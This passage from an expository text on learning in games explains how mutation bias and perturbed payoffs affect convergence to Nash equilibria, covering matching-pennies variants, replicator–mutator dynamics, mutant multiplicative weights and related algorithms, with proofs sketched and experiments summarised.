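where c_s is the probability towards which mutation pulls it. The right-hand side is less than μx_s because c_s is positive. Dividing by x_s shows that no action pays μ or more above the agent's average. So the rest point is an approximate equilibrium in any game, with any number of agents. Whether the agents ever get there is another matter.

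### Which equilibria survive as mutation vanishes

As μ goes to zero, the rest points can accumulate only at Nash equilibria, but which equilibrium they approach may depend on c. Bauer, Broom and Alonso call an equilibrium a mutation limit if, for every c that gives all actions a positive probability, some sequence of rest points approaches it.

Suppose agent 1 in matching pennies has a third action, C, which is a copy of B. In equilibrium it plays A half the time and can divide the other half between B and C in any way. Mutation divides that half in proportion to c, so a different c leads to a different equilibrium. No single equilibrium is therefore a mutation limit, but the set of all of them is. Bauer and colleagues prove that every game has a mutation limit in this wider sense, and that a game with finitely many equilibria has at least one mutation limit that is a single point.

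For a learner, it matters more whether the nearby rest points attract. A mutation limit is attracting if, for every c, these rest points are stable once μ is small enough. Strict equilibria always qualify, and so does the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies. The mixed equilibrium of the typewriter game does not, because its eigenvalues are 2/3 and −2/3 and mutation lowers both by about μ, so one stays positive when μ is small. This is not a problem in that game, since the agents can settle at a strict equilibrium instead.

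In three-player matching pennies, player 1 wins by choosing the same action as player 2, player 2 by choosing the same as player 3, and player 3 by choosing a different one from player 1. The only equilibrium is for all three to play at even odds. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the eigenvalues at this equilibrium are −1 and 1/2 ± 0.87i, so the strategies spiral outwards unless μ exceeds 1/2. The game therefore has no attracting mutation limit, and lowering μ to reduce the bias makes the outward spiral worse.

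Plain trembles don't help in this game either. With positive payoffs, λ close to zero and small ε, the agents rotate through the six profiles at which exactly one agent loses. Here even the time averages of joint play don't match the mixed equilibrium. Each agent plays A half of the time, but the two profiles at which everyone loses almost never occur, while independent mixing would produce each of them one time in eight.

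Learning can also fail to settle in two-player games that aren't zero-sum. Chakraborty and colleagues report oscillations and chaos in some versions of rock-paper-scissors, even with additive mistakes. They also cite a result by Toupo and Strogatz about a single population that plays rock-paper-scissors against itself. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −(1 + k), with k > 0, the equilibrium is stable only when the mutation rate is above k/18.

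Such failures are to be expected. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled dynamics, in which agents don't use each other's payoffs, can converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Bauer and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly cover mutation, which guarantees at most that agents get close to an equilibrium.

### Mutation-bias learning in experiments

Mutation-bias learning has two variants. The simpler one, described earlier, includes the pull towards c in the strategy update. The other keeps an estimate for each action, applies the mutation to the estimates, and chooses actions by a logistic formula, as many Q-learners do.

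For the simple variant, Bauer and colleagues prove that the agents follow the replicator–mutator equation ever more closely over any fixed stretch of mean-field time as the step size goes to zero. Suppose the game has a single equilibrium, in which everyone uses all actions, and this equilibrium is an attracting mutation limit. Then, for suitable settings, the agents also visit any given neighbourhood of it infinitely often. This guarantee is fairly weak, because infinitely many visits could still take up only a small share of the time.

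They compared both variants with frequency-adjusted Q-learning and with WoLF-PHC, which learns faster when losing than when winning. Each test used ten starting points.

- **Matching pennies.** All four algorithms generally approached the equilibrium. The simple variant was the slowest, but it fluctuated much less than the logistic one, by a factor of 5 to 10 at μ = 1/40. One run of frequency-adjusted Q-learning got trapped near the edge.
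- **Rock-paper-scissors with 3, 5 and 9 actions.** With three actions, all four approached the equilibrium. With five, frequency-adjusted Q-learning split into two groups of runs that ended in different places. With nine, the logistic variant split too, WoLF-PHC got stuck near the edges, and only the simple variant still reached the equilibrium reliably.
- **Three-player matching pennies.** All four ended up in what looked like a stable cycle, as the eigenvalues predict for the simple variant. WoLF-PHC is known to reach the equilibrium if it learns three times as fast when losing as when winning, but here the ratio was two.

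The comparison with nine actions isn't entirely even, because the simple variant used a step size of 0.0001, one-fiftieth of that used by the logistic variant and frequency-adjusted Q-learning, and small steps make an algorithm follow its mean-field equation. Bauer and colleagues accept that other settings might work for the competing algorithms. They argue that nobody would know where to look for them, whereas the equation for the simple variant can be checked in advance.

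Stronger mutation speeds up convergence but moves the rest point farther from the equilibrium. In the asymmetric game above, at a step size of 0.0001, the distance to the rest point halves about every 100,000 steps for μ = 1/20 and every 200,000 for μ = 1/40, but the rest point for μ = 1/40 is half as far from the equilibrium. Bauer and colleagues suggest starting with strong mutation and reducing it over time. For example, each agent could keep its mutation rate slightly below what it could currently gain by switching. They conjecture that this would improve the trade-off but haven't proved it.

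### Perturbed payoffs in zero-sum games

Computer scientists arrived at the same equation while looking for fast ways to solve zero-sum games. A standard method is follow-the-regularised-leader, in which each agent adds up what every action would have earned so far and plays the strategy with the highest total payoff after subtracting a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. With an entropy penalty, this gives the multiplicative weights rule, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its total payoff.

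The average of the strategies converges to an equilibrium in these games, but the strategies themselves cycle or diverge. In a large game, storing and averaging them takes memory and computing time, and averaging introduces further errors if a neural network represents the strategy. Researchers therefore want last-iterate convergence, where the current strategies approach the equilibrium.

Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, achieve this by adding

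μ(c_s − x_s)/x_s

to the payoff of each action s. With μ = 0.05 and c_s = 1/2, an action that the agent plays half of the time gets no bonus, while one that it plays 1% of the time gets a bonus of 2.45, more than any payoff difference in matching pennies. In continuous time and with the entropy penalty, the method is equivalent to the replicator–mutator equation.

With mutation, the strategies provably approach the rest point exponentially fast in every two-player zero-sum game. The proof measures the strategies' distance from the rest point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. In the formula for how this distance changes over time, the two agents' payoff terms cancel because one agent's gain is the other's loss. Only the mutation terms remain, and they always reduce the distance. The result doesn't carry over to games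 like three-player matching pennies because the payoff terms don't cancel there.

At the rest point, the two agents' possible gains from switching add up to at most 2μ. In simulations, the mutant version converged faster than the standard one. It also converged when agents saw only the payoffs of the actions they had played. The theory didn't cover that case, and the competing methods failed to converge in it.

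Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, extend the theory to discrete steps with mutant multiplicative weights. Here the step size has to shrink in proportion to μ, and matching pennies shows why. With payoffs of 1 and −1, one step of size ε multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by about

1 − 2εμ + ε²(1 + μ²).

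Without mutation this is 1 + ε², so plain multiplicative weights spiral outwards at any step size. With mutation, the distance shrinks only if ε is below 2μ/(1 + μ²). At the best step size, the distance halves in about 140 steps for μ = 0.1 and about 14,000 for μ = 0.01. Cutting the mutation rate tenfold therefore makes convergence take about a hundred times as long, a greater slowdown than the continuous equation suggests.

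Abe and colleagues also show that the strategies converge to the rest point with probability one when agents observe payoffs with random noise. Optimistic multiplicative weights, a rival method that gives extra weight to recent payoffs, converges exponentially fast to the exact equilibrium in suitable games when agents observe payoffs exactly, but with noise it may diverge or cycle. In their experiments, the mutant version came closer to equilibrium than either the plain or the optimistic version, with and without noise. Even the noisy agents have more information than trembling ones, since they see a payoff for every action at every step, not just for the one they played.

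### Moving the reference strategy

Mutation causes the bias by pulling the agents towards a fixed reference strategy c, which is usually not an equilibrium. If c were an equilibrium, the pull would vanish there and the rest point would be exact. Nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, but after some time the agents' current strategies are a better guess than even odds. Both mutant algorithms therefore copy the current strategy into c every N steps. Abe and colleagues prove for mutant multiplicative weights that this leads to an exact equilibrium, with or without noise, if N is chosen suitably.

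In the asymmetric game above, with μ = 1/20 and the reference c set to even odds, the agents settle about 1 percentage point from the equilibrium. If they then make this point the new c and settle again, the error falls to about 0.05 percentage points. Close to the equilibrium, each further round reduces the error to about 5% of its previous value.

Moving the reference also makes strong mutation the faster choice, even though μ = 1 gave the worst rest point in the table. At μ = 1, each round leaves 71% of the error, but the agents settle in about 3 units of time, compared with about 60 at μ = 1/20. Nine such rounds reduce the error to 5% in about 27 units, less than half the time of one round at μ = 1/20.

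*Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023) presents a more general method that includes mutation as a special case. The method changes each player's payoff according to the distance between the player's current strategy and a reference, called the slingshot strategy, which is updated from time to time. Designers can choose how to measure the distance.

*On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2025) studies perturbation in a harder setting, where games unfold over several moves and agents learn from sampled play. In its experiments, perturbation consistently improved the current strategies, which saves the memory and computation that averaging would need.

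*The Harder Path* (2026) studies agents who, like trembling agents, see only the outcome of the actions played and have to estimate the payoffs of the others. Its algorithm perturbs the game with a regularisation term of strength τ, which creates the same trade-off. A larger τ makes the strategies converge faster but moves the equilibrium, and the amount agents could gain by switching can grow in proportion to τ.

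Most of these methods need careful tuning of the perturbation strength, as *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) points out. The paper instead uses Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, an older equation that needs no perturbation. Under this equation, an action gains probability if its payoff is higher than the agent's current average, even if the agent has never played it. Non-Nash profiles are therefore not rest points, and agents can leave them without trembles. But an agent can follow the equation only if it can find out the payoffs of its unused actions, which agents in the earlier games learn through trembles.
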